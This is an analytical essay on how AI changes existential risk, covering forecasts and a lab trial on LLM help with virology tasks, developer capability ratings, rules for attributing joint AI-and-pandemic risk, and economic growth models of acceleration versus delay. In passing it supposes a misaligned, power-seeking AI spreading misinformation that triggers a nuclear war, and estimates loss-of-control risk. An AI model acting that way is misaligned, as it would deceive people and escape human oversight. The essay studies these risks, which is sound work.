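Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 was now 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median was still 0.3% in a later survey of 77 forecasters. The comparison is loose because that survey had different participants and covered a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the experts may have imagined the test score as part of much wider progress in AI and cared less about the score itself.

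The 0.3% baseline includes some chance that LLMs will be helping attackers in 2028, because the experts made no assumption about LLMs when they gave it. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, the risk without AI is below 0.3%, and AI could multiply it by more than five, the ratio of 1.5% to 0.3%.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000. Covid-19 killed far more and was not an existential catastrophe. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic between 2026 and 2100 would be about 20%. Williams reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1% and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Together, these figures imply that between one in 20 and one in 2,000 such epidemics would end in extinction. The surveys had different participants, so these ratios are only rough.

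A five-fold increase in epidemics that kill 100,000 people would not necessarily mean a five-fold increase in extinction risk. If AI mainly helped novices copy known pathogens, it would probably raise the risk of these smaller epidemics more than the risk of extinction. If it mainly helped experts design new pathogens, it might have a larger effect on extinction risk.

### A laboratory trial with novices

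*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked independently on five general laboratory tasks that modelled parts of making a virus.

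The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success.

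The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. LLM users were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

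These intervals make a five-fold improvement unlikely for novices with mid-2025 LLMs. But the risk of an epidemic depends on more than a novice's chance of success. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Their median forecast for the probability of a large outbreak was then 0.7%. It was 0.3% if only 5% of the LLM group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did.

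A simple model fits these answers well. Suppose novices account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, and the other 0.2 come from experts, governments and laboratory accidents, which the forecast also covered. If AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the total is

0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%.

With a ten-fold improvement, the risk is 1.2%, close to the forecasters' estimate of 1.3%. In this model, removing AI after a five-fold improvement would reduce the risk by 57%. The reduction would be about 10% with the trial's estimate of a 1.32-fold improvement on the core tasks, and about 31% with that estimate's upper limit of 2.35.

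*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers who act alone. It estimates that their annual risk of causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if a study of operational risk also found significant effects. At two million deaths per epidemic, this would mean about 10,000 more expected deaths a year. Removing AI would then cut the risk from lone attackers by 83%, but it would cut the total risk of epidemics by less because AI might add less to the risk from other causes.

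The trial's results surprised the forecasters. Their median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

LLMs helped novices more on computer-based biology tasks than in the laboratory trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of these tasks, and those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. One explanation is that practical skill limits what novices can do with good advice. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

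But the advice itself was often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' conversations with the LLMs and their laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 LLM users as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. The success rate in the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%, so a lack of practical skill explains less of the failure than the original analysis suggested. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. They expect newer models to help novices more, but only another trial could confirm this.

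The trial also left out some obstacles that attackers would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, warns that the trial directly tested only whether AI can help novices with laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder.

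### What developers report about newer models

Developers describe a model's abilities and risks in system cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the models as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (its "CB-1" level) but not novel ones ("CB-2"). Anthropic says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited, though uncertain, help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons.

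In its 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research, OpenAI likewise found that the model met its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry but not the next one, "Critical".

Such levels are the developers' own judgements of what a model can do, and do not measure how often somebody would use it to cause a pandemic. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 also describes the model without safeguards, so it overstates the help a protected version would give. But if AI helps well-resourced attackers, it could increase part of the 0.2 points that the simple model held fixed, and even a perfect trial with novices would not detect this. Help with novel weapons would matter most for existential risk if, as Ord argues, the main danger comes from deliberately designed pathogens.

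Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks models such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to a September 2026 New York Times analysis reported by the Greek site enikos.gr. The analysis describes models that learn directly from biological data as more dangerous.

### Attributing a five-fold increase

Suppose the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century would be 1% without AI, and AI raises it to 5%. Removing AI would remove four of the five points, or 80%. Removing the capability to engineer pathogens would remove all five. The removal shares sum to 180%, as attributable fractions can when a disease needs several causes together. In general, if AI multiplies the risk by m, its removal share of pandemic risk is

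1 − 1/m.

AI's share of pandemic risk is 50% if AI doubles the risk and 90% if it multiplies the risk by ten. The share rises slowly once the multiplier is large, so whether AI makes pandemics five or ten times as likely has little effect on its share, though it has a large effect on how likely a pandemic is.

Suppose there is also a 5% risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI without any pandemic. For simplicity, assume that there are no other risks and that no two catastrophes would occur in the same history. The total risk is then 10%. A researcher who counts every catastrophe that depends on AI will report 9%, and one who counts every engineered pandemic will report 5%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 14% because both include the four percentage points from AI-assisted pandemics.

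Analysts can avoid this by choosing one of three rules.

| Accounting rule | AI | Engineered pandemics | Joint category | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (add both reports) | 9% | 5% | – | 14% |
| Final cause | 5% | 5% | – | 10% |
| Initiating cause | 8% | 2% | – | 10% |
| Separate joint category | 5% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

The final-cause rule assigns a catastrophe to whatever does the harm directly, so every engineered pandemic counts as a pandemic, even if AI helped make it. This rule is the easiest to apply, but it can greatly understate AI's role. RAND considered three ways AI might cause extinction, and the rule would count them as nuclear, biological and climate risks. An analyst could then conclude that AI poses almost no risk, even if none of those catastrophes would happen without AI.

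The initiating-cause rule assigns the catastrophe to whatever started the chain of events. The table assumes that in three of the four joint points, the attack began because AI made it seem feasible, and that in the fourth, the attacker had already started when AI removed an obstacle. These cases would be hard to tell apart in practice. The attacker's decision could also count as the start, in which case neither technology is the initiating cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, so for now the initiator would be a person.

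With a separate joint category, readers can still calculate how much risk removing either technology would prevent. Removing AI prevents the AI and joint catastrophes, which make up nine points, and removing engineered pathogens prevents five. Readers who need a single share for each source can also divide the joint points. The Shapley value gives AI seven points and engineered pandemics three. The other two rules don't keep enough information for these calculations.

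The drawback is that the number of categories grows quickly. Three technologies need up to seven, and ten need up to 1,023. An analyst would have to keep only the combinations that matter most, and AI combined with engineered pathogens is an obvious choice.

The effect of removing AI from Ord's table depends on how joint risk is treated. If the sources are independent, removing AI eliminates only the AI row and reduces the total by 51%. But if AI multiplies the risk from engineered pandemics by five, removing it also eliminates four fifths of the pandemic row, and the total falls by 65%. The fivefold increase is an illustration that Ord did not propose.

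### Loss of control and other routes

The 2023 EA Forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to divide the whole existential risk from AI in a similar way. It assumes that by 2070 developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human professionals on all economically valuable cognitive tasks. It separates catastrophes in which humans lose control of the AI from those in which people misuse AI they still control or competition between its users goes badly wrong.

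| Outcome | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The paper uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but covers the next 1,000 years. Its "other routes" include engineered pandemics, AI-assisted nuclear war, lasting totalitarian rule and permanently poor values or institutions, so the 6.0% is not an estimate of the risk from AI-assisted pandemics alone.

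The calculation starts with two Metaculus forecasts from May 2023: a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying them gives about 17%, and dividing that by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%.

The authors then divided the 26% among 16 scenarios. These differ in how intensely developers or countries compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one AI system or several become dominant, and whether the AI tries to do what its operators want. For each scenario, they estimated how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity could recover. They assigned 65% of catastrophes to the other routes, but thought that only 36% of those would be unrecoverable, compared with 63% of catastrophes from loss of control. The existential risk from loss of control is therefore almost equal to that from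 the other routes combined.

Mixed cases count as loss of control. For example, if a misaligned AI seeking power spread misinformation that led to a nuclear war, the war would go in the first column. This is close to the initiating-cause rule. Under the final-cause rule, the war would count as a nuclear catastrophe, and the 5.7% figure would be lower.

The starting figure may also exclude some of the catastrophes that the model later assigns to other routes. Forecasters who put AI-assisted pandemics under Metaculus's separate question on biotechnology would have left them out of the 46% for AI. Newer Metaculus values, a 35% chance of a catastrophe (August 2025) and a 25% chance that it would be due to AI (June 2026), would make the two existential risks much lower, at about 3% each. The split between them would not change, because it comes entirely from the scenarios.

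The group used single numbers instead of ranges, and acknowledged that it had not had time to test its main claims thoroughly. One author told a critic that they could have done better by talking to at least a few researchers. The equal split is therefore one group's judgement, but it shows that an estimate such as Carlsmith's, which covers only AI that seeks power, might miss half of the existential risk from AI.

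### AI as protection against pandemics

AI can also make pandemics less dangerous by helping researchers develop vaccines and treatments or detect outbreaks sooner. In 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent the misuse of AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company Radical Numerics says it has developed a model that can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. These projects don't show how much defensive work will reduce the risk.

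According to the 2023 estimate, AI would help defenders but would help attackers much more. The critic replied that familiar measures, such as early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production, would also work against a pandemic made with AI. The disagreement is partly about how powerful the AI would be, since the critic doubted that AI below superhuman level could produce the most frightening threats.

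The effect on AI's share depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose AI multiplies the number of dangerous outbreaks by m, and multiplies the chance that each one becomes an existential catastrophe by v. AI's removal share of pandemic risk is then

1 − 1/(m × v).

If AI makes outbreaks five times as common and halves the danger from each, pandemic risk rises from 1% to 2.5%, and AI's removal share is 60%. If AI instead reduces the danger from each outbreak by 80%, the two effects cancel and the share is zero. If it reduces the danger by 90%, pandemic risk falls to 0.5%. Removing AI would then double the risk, so its removal share is −100%.

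None of the three accounting rules would show this benefit, because they count only the catastrophes that happen. In the last example, 0.4 of the remaining 0.5 percentage points would still come from attacks that needed AI's help, so a table with a joint category would show AI involved in 80% of the pandemic risk, even though that risk would be twice as high without AI. Preventing the AI-assisted attacks while keeping the vaccines and early detection would be best, and would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

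## Growth models with one dangerous technology and with many

Stopping AI might raise total risk if AI would prevent some catastrophes as well as cause others. Economists study such choices with growth models in which new technology makes people richer but may also destroy them. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built models in which AI is the only existential risk. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner combine all technologies in one hazard rate. Jones's results often favour caution about AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's usually favour faster progress. A major reason for the difference is that only Jones treats a world without advanced AI as safe.

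### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, five times the usual US rate, but each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and consumption stays constant afterwards.

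The best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where c is consumption, ū is a constant that reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. If γ is 1, the function becomes logarithmic and has no upper limit.

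Society should keep using the AI until

δ × v(c) = g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that this takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times as high, and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already 6, it should not use the AI at all.

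Jones says that he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2%. In his second model, AI carries a single risk at the moment of adoption. He calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile, so he does not need to assume a value.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
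| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify much more, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption. If AI halves the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality, because people have more to lose. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the extra years of life for future people count more.

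Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and that view would lower the cutoffs.

The model also has no existential risk in a world that rejects AI. This background risk is easy to add, because Jones shows that only the sum of mortality and existential risk affects the calculation. Suppose other technologies carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and AI raises growth to 10% without affecting ordinary mortality. If successful AI ended the background risk, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 9.6% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 6.6% with γ at 3. If AI left the background risk unchanged, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be 5.0%, almost the same as Jones's 4.9%. Background risk therefore changes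 the decision mainly if AI would reduce it.

### Spending on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

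In the main version of the model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1%, which people face after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In Jones's March 2025 draft, the best policy when counting only the interests of people alive today is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If society also values one future generation of the same size, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

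Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 33.1% of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The draft's equation appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year, which would make these percentages too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. If the cost of all ten years is counted and the other assumptions are kept, spending is worthwhile only when AI risk exceeds about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP a year is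 the best choice at a risk of 10%. The argument for very large spending would then require a risk estimate like Carlsmith's revised one.

Other existential risks enter this model only through the discount factor, because someone who may die in a different catastrophe gains less from surviving AI. Jones cites Ord for the view that these other risks are small enough to make little difference. A background risk of 0.1% a year would reduce the ten-year discount factor by only 1%. The same risk would matter more to someone who values people living many centuries from now. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a related model in which individual mortality and extinction risk both lead people to discount the future, so acknowledging the danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

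### One hazard rate for all technologies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) starts from a world that is already dangerous. Technology, A, rises over time, and the hazard rate δ depends on its current level. A level of technology can include both dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines, and δ reflects their combined effect. The model covers human-made catastrophes that cause extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare.

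The probability that humanity survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫ δ(A) dt),

where the integral runs from now to t. Over all future time, this integral is the cumulative risk, X, and humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is e^(−X). If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain. If X is finite, humanity might survive indefinitely, but this requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero.

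Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. Each level of technology contributes to cumulative risk its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and therefore the level's contribution.

Suppose humanity faces a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% a year for another 50, before it reaches technology that makes it completely safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, which gives an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage takes 25 years and the chance falls to 9.5%. But the chance of catastrophe during the first 50 years rises from 4.9% to 9.5%, because humanity reaches the more dangerous stage sooner. People living through those decades might reasonably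 conclude that faster progress had made the world more dangerous, even though it improved the chance of long-term survival.

If technology stopped advancing in the first stage, the hazard rate would stay at 0.1% forever. For the first 200 years, the accumulated risk would be lower than if humanity went through both stages at the original speed. After that it would be higher, and it would eventually approach 100%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about a world that kept returning to the technology of 1924. Its annual risk might be low, but it would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century until one of them ended in catastrophe.

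Faster progress cannot raise the long-run probability of catastrophe in this model, because either X is finite and acceleration reduces it, or X is infinite and catastrophe happens anyway. In the infinite case, acceleration can still lower civilisation's life expectancy, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last 1,000 years. If faster progress soon raised the rate permanently to 1%, it could expect closer to 100. Most people would care about losing those centuries, even though the probability of eventual catastrophe is 100% in both cases.

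Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if any existing technology is dangerous, progress can reduce the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for more safety.

### Safety as a luxury

The basic model gives no reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can sacrifice some consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. If technology allows a maximum consumption of A and the planner permits a fraction x of it, then

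consumption = A × x, and δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant. Progress raises the hazard rate if x stays the same, and sacrificing consumption lowers it. The model also requires β to be greater than α. This means that people can keep their old standard of living, devote all the gains from new technology to safety, and see the hazard rate fall. If that were impossible, humanity could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

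Poor societies have urgent uses for extra consumption, so the planner at first gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises. As people become richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their welfare, and their lives become more valuable by comparison. Eventually the planner gives up enough consumption for the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution can rise and then fall as a country gets richer. In the original draft, Aschenbrenner called the dangerous middle period a "time of perils" and warned that humanity might not be able to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk rose too quickly with the size of the economy.

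Long-term survival also requires the planner's γ to be above 1. In Jones's first model, a γ above 1 makes people unwilling to gamble their lives for more consumption, so they use dangerous AI only briefly or not at all. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it makes rich people willing to give up consumption for safety, which is a reason to become rich sooner. Both results follow from the declining value of extra consumption. The policies differ because Jones's society can stay safe by stopping its use of AI, whereas in the other model the danger would continue.

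Some catastrophe models lack this wealth effect, such as Martin and Pindyck's, in which a catastrophe reduces consumption by a fixed proportion. A 2016 model by Jones includes it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that growth in Jones's model is not harmful in itself but competes with safety for inventors, and that society gives safety more priority as it becomes richer.

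Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate their result with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Following the economist Nicholas Stern, they set the hazard rate at about 0.1% in year 75, which represents the present. They choose other values so that the rate starts to fall about 25 years later. Humanity's chance of surviving all human-made risks from year 75 onward is about 65% in this simulation. In the long run, the hazard rate declines by only 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years.

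If technology in the model suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, the jump removes ten years of annual risk at 0.1% or slightly more. This lowers the cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A longer acceleration can have a further benefit if people expect it. The prospect of a better future makes survival more valuable, so the planner may start spending more on safety before the extra wealth arrives.

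A forum *Summary* of David Thorstad's work reports his objection to the 2020 version of the model, which linked existential risk to consumption. He argues that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. But it still assumes that people can always buy enough safety by giving up some consumption. That assumption would fail if a new technology let one person kill everyone and no amount of money could prevent it.

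### Dangers that come from new technology

State risk depends on how long humanity remains in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons, while transition risk comes from developing something new. Bostrom, who introduced this distinction, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. If all the danger came from new inventions, it would be perfectly safe to stop inventing.

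Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If society makes no sacrifices for safety, doubling the speed multiplies the risk from each stretch of technology by

2^(ζ−1).

When ζ is 0, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and doubling the speed of technological progress halves the risk. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's AI model, each invention carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed makes no difference. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one invention before making the next.

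Safety policy can change this result. Once a society has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values for β and γ, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. Faster invention raises the immediate danger, so the planner adopts stricter safety measures. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that one measure can protect against several new dangers. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens may do this, but safety equipment that each laboratory must buy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their treatment of transition risk is far from thorough, and that acceleration would probably raise the risk in other plausible models.

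The December 2025 version gives more attention to the best speed of progress. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage about the case in which transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Progress can then be too fast, but as long as there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimises total risk is above zero.

A simple example shows why. Let the annual hazard rate be s + kg², where s is state risk, g is the growth rate of technology and k is a constant. The time needed to cross a given stretch of technology is proportional to 1/g, so the total risk from that stretch is proportional to

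s/g + kg.

Total risk is lowest when g = √(s/k), the speed at which state risk and transition risk are equal. If both are 0.1% a year at 2% growth, the safest speed is 2%. If transition risk is only 0.025% at that speed, the safest speed is 4%. If s is zero, the safest speed is zero. 2PM concludes that organisations facing danger should speed up instead of slowing down, but the passage it quotes supports this only below the safest speed, which nobody has measured.

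### Delaying superintelligence

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same distinction to superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. It treats creating superintelligence as a single dangerous step. Delay gives researchers more time to make that step safe but leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. If the step goes well, the AI can eliminate the remaining risks.

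The author guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimates, a year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. Nuclear war, climate change and other existing human-made dangers add little more. The main reason to hurry is that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, might arrive before superintelligence can protect people from them.

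The paper concludes that delay reduces total risk if the background risk is below about 1% a year. The limit is closer to 2% with the paper's own starting point of a 50% risk from AI, because surviving the extra year matters only if the AI then turns out to be safe. Ord's 2020 estimates for risks other than AI combine to 8.7% for a century, or about 0.09% a year. At that level, delay would reduce total risk if safety research progressed anywhere near as fast as the author guessed. The paper also lists complications that could raise AI risk during a delay, including war and a surplus of computing hardware that might make later AI progress more abrupt.

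The trade-off is clearer with a smaller AI risk. Suppose superintelligence carries a one-time risk of 10%, other risks amount to 0.1% a year, and successful AI would end them. Without a delay, humanity survives with probability 90%. With a 50-year delay, it first has to survive the background risk, which it does with probability e^(−0.05), or 95.1%. If AI risk is then r, delay improves the chance of survival only if

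0.951 × (1 − r) > 0.90.

AI risk must therefore fall below about 5.4%. In a model with no background risk, any fall from 10% would be enough. The next table gives the threshold for other delays and background risks.

| Background risk per year | 10-year delay | 50-year delay | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
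| 0.5% | 5.4% | Delay cannot help | Delay cannot help |

With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting more than about 105 years would reduce humanity's chance of survival even if the AI became perfectly safe.

These results depend on how AI affects the other risks. If AI would leave them unchanged, people would face the same background risk with or without the delay, and any fall in AI risk would make waiting worthwhile. If AI would halve the background risk, its own risk would have to fall below 7.7% to justify a 50-year delay. If AI would double the background risk, for example by helping people make pathogens, the delay would reduce total risk even if AI's one-time risk rose, as long as it stayed below 14.4%.

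Delay also changes AI's share of the total risk. If people build the AI now, the total is 10% and AI is the first cause of every catastrophe. If they wait 50 years and AI risk falls to 5.4%, the total is still about 10%, but 4.9 points come from other sources and 5.1 from AI. The delay reduces AI's share as first cause from 100% to 51% but does not make humanity any safer.

AI's removal share depends on the period. Over one century, never building the AI would reduce the total probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, which is the probability from background risk alone, so AI's removal share is 5%. Over five centuries, never building it would raise the total from 10% to 39%, so its removal share is about −290%.

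Delay can also increase risk in a model that includes only AI, if existing AI systems are already dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Each month of operating a powerful system adds risk, and so does each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of operating risk and leaves the risk from the advances unchanged, so it reduces total risk only if people use the extra time for sufficiently productive safety research.

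In Gan's scenario, the risk of losing control of AI at full speed is 75%, a judgement he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same figure and divides the underlying hazard equally between running existing AI systems and advancing to new ones. If every stage of development took twice as long and safety research made no further progress, the risk would rise to 87.5%. But in that model, a year of safety research multiplies later hazards by about 0.36. A year of research at the start would therefore reduce the risk from 75% to about 39%, if that year added no danger of its own. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this way, so the benefit of a pause is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

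### Technologies that advance at different speeds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for acceleration applies when everything that determines the hazard rate speeds up together. In the example of AI and background risk, a balanced slowdown would delay both AI and AI safety research. After a 50-year delay, AI would still carry a 10% risk, and the added years of background risk would raise the total from 10% to 14.4%. Delaying only the dangerous AI while safety research continues could reduce the total, so their result does not rule out a pause on AI.

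They give their own example of an unbalanced acceleration that makes catastrophe certain. The hazard rate is the level of dangerous technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a protective factor that falls as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of the level of technology. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of 13.5%. If dangerous technology grows faster, with k at 1.5, the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and the probability of survival is zero.

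For this reason, they accept that helping vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also support regulating dangerous technologies, since a major benefit of growth in their model is that it brings stricter regulation sooner. The model gives no estimate of how much faster vaccines would have to advance than pathogen engineering, or AI safety research than AI, because it does not represent them separately.

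### Rivalry and safety policy

The argument about wealth assumes that a planner eventually balances the cost of safety against its benefits. In a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019, Carl Shulman questions whether low consumption is the main obstacle. He argues that fear of rivals drives spending on war and dangerous technology. A rich country with plenty of consumption to spare may still refuse to give up a weapon or slow its AI research if it thinks another country won't do the same.

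A country that counts only harm to its own people also has too little incentive to protect the world. A country with a tenth of the world's population suffers about a tenth of the deaths from a global catastrophe, but all the losses from its own restraint. Growth could make each country more willing to pay for safety without removing this difference. It could also give rivals more money for weapons, and the hazard rate might then never reach the falling part of the Kuznets curve.

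Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that poor policy can weaken or reverse their result, but respond that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current spending to reduce existential risk is far from optimal. Poor policy is a serious problem for a general case for acceleration, because countries have competed over dangerous weapons for decades and nothing in the model implies that they will stop as they become richer.

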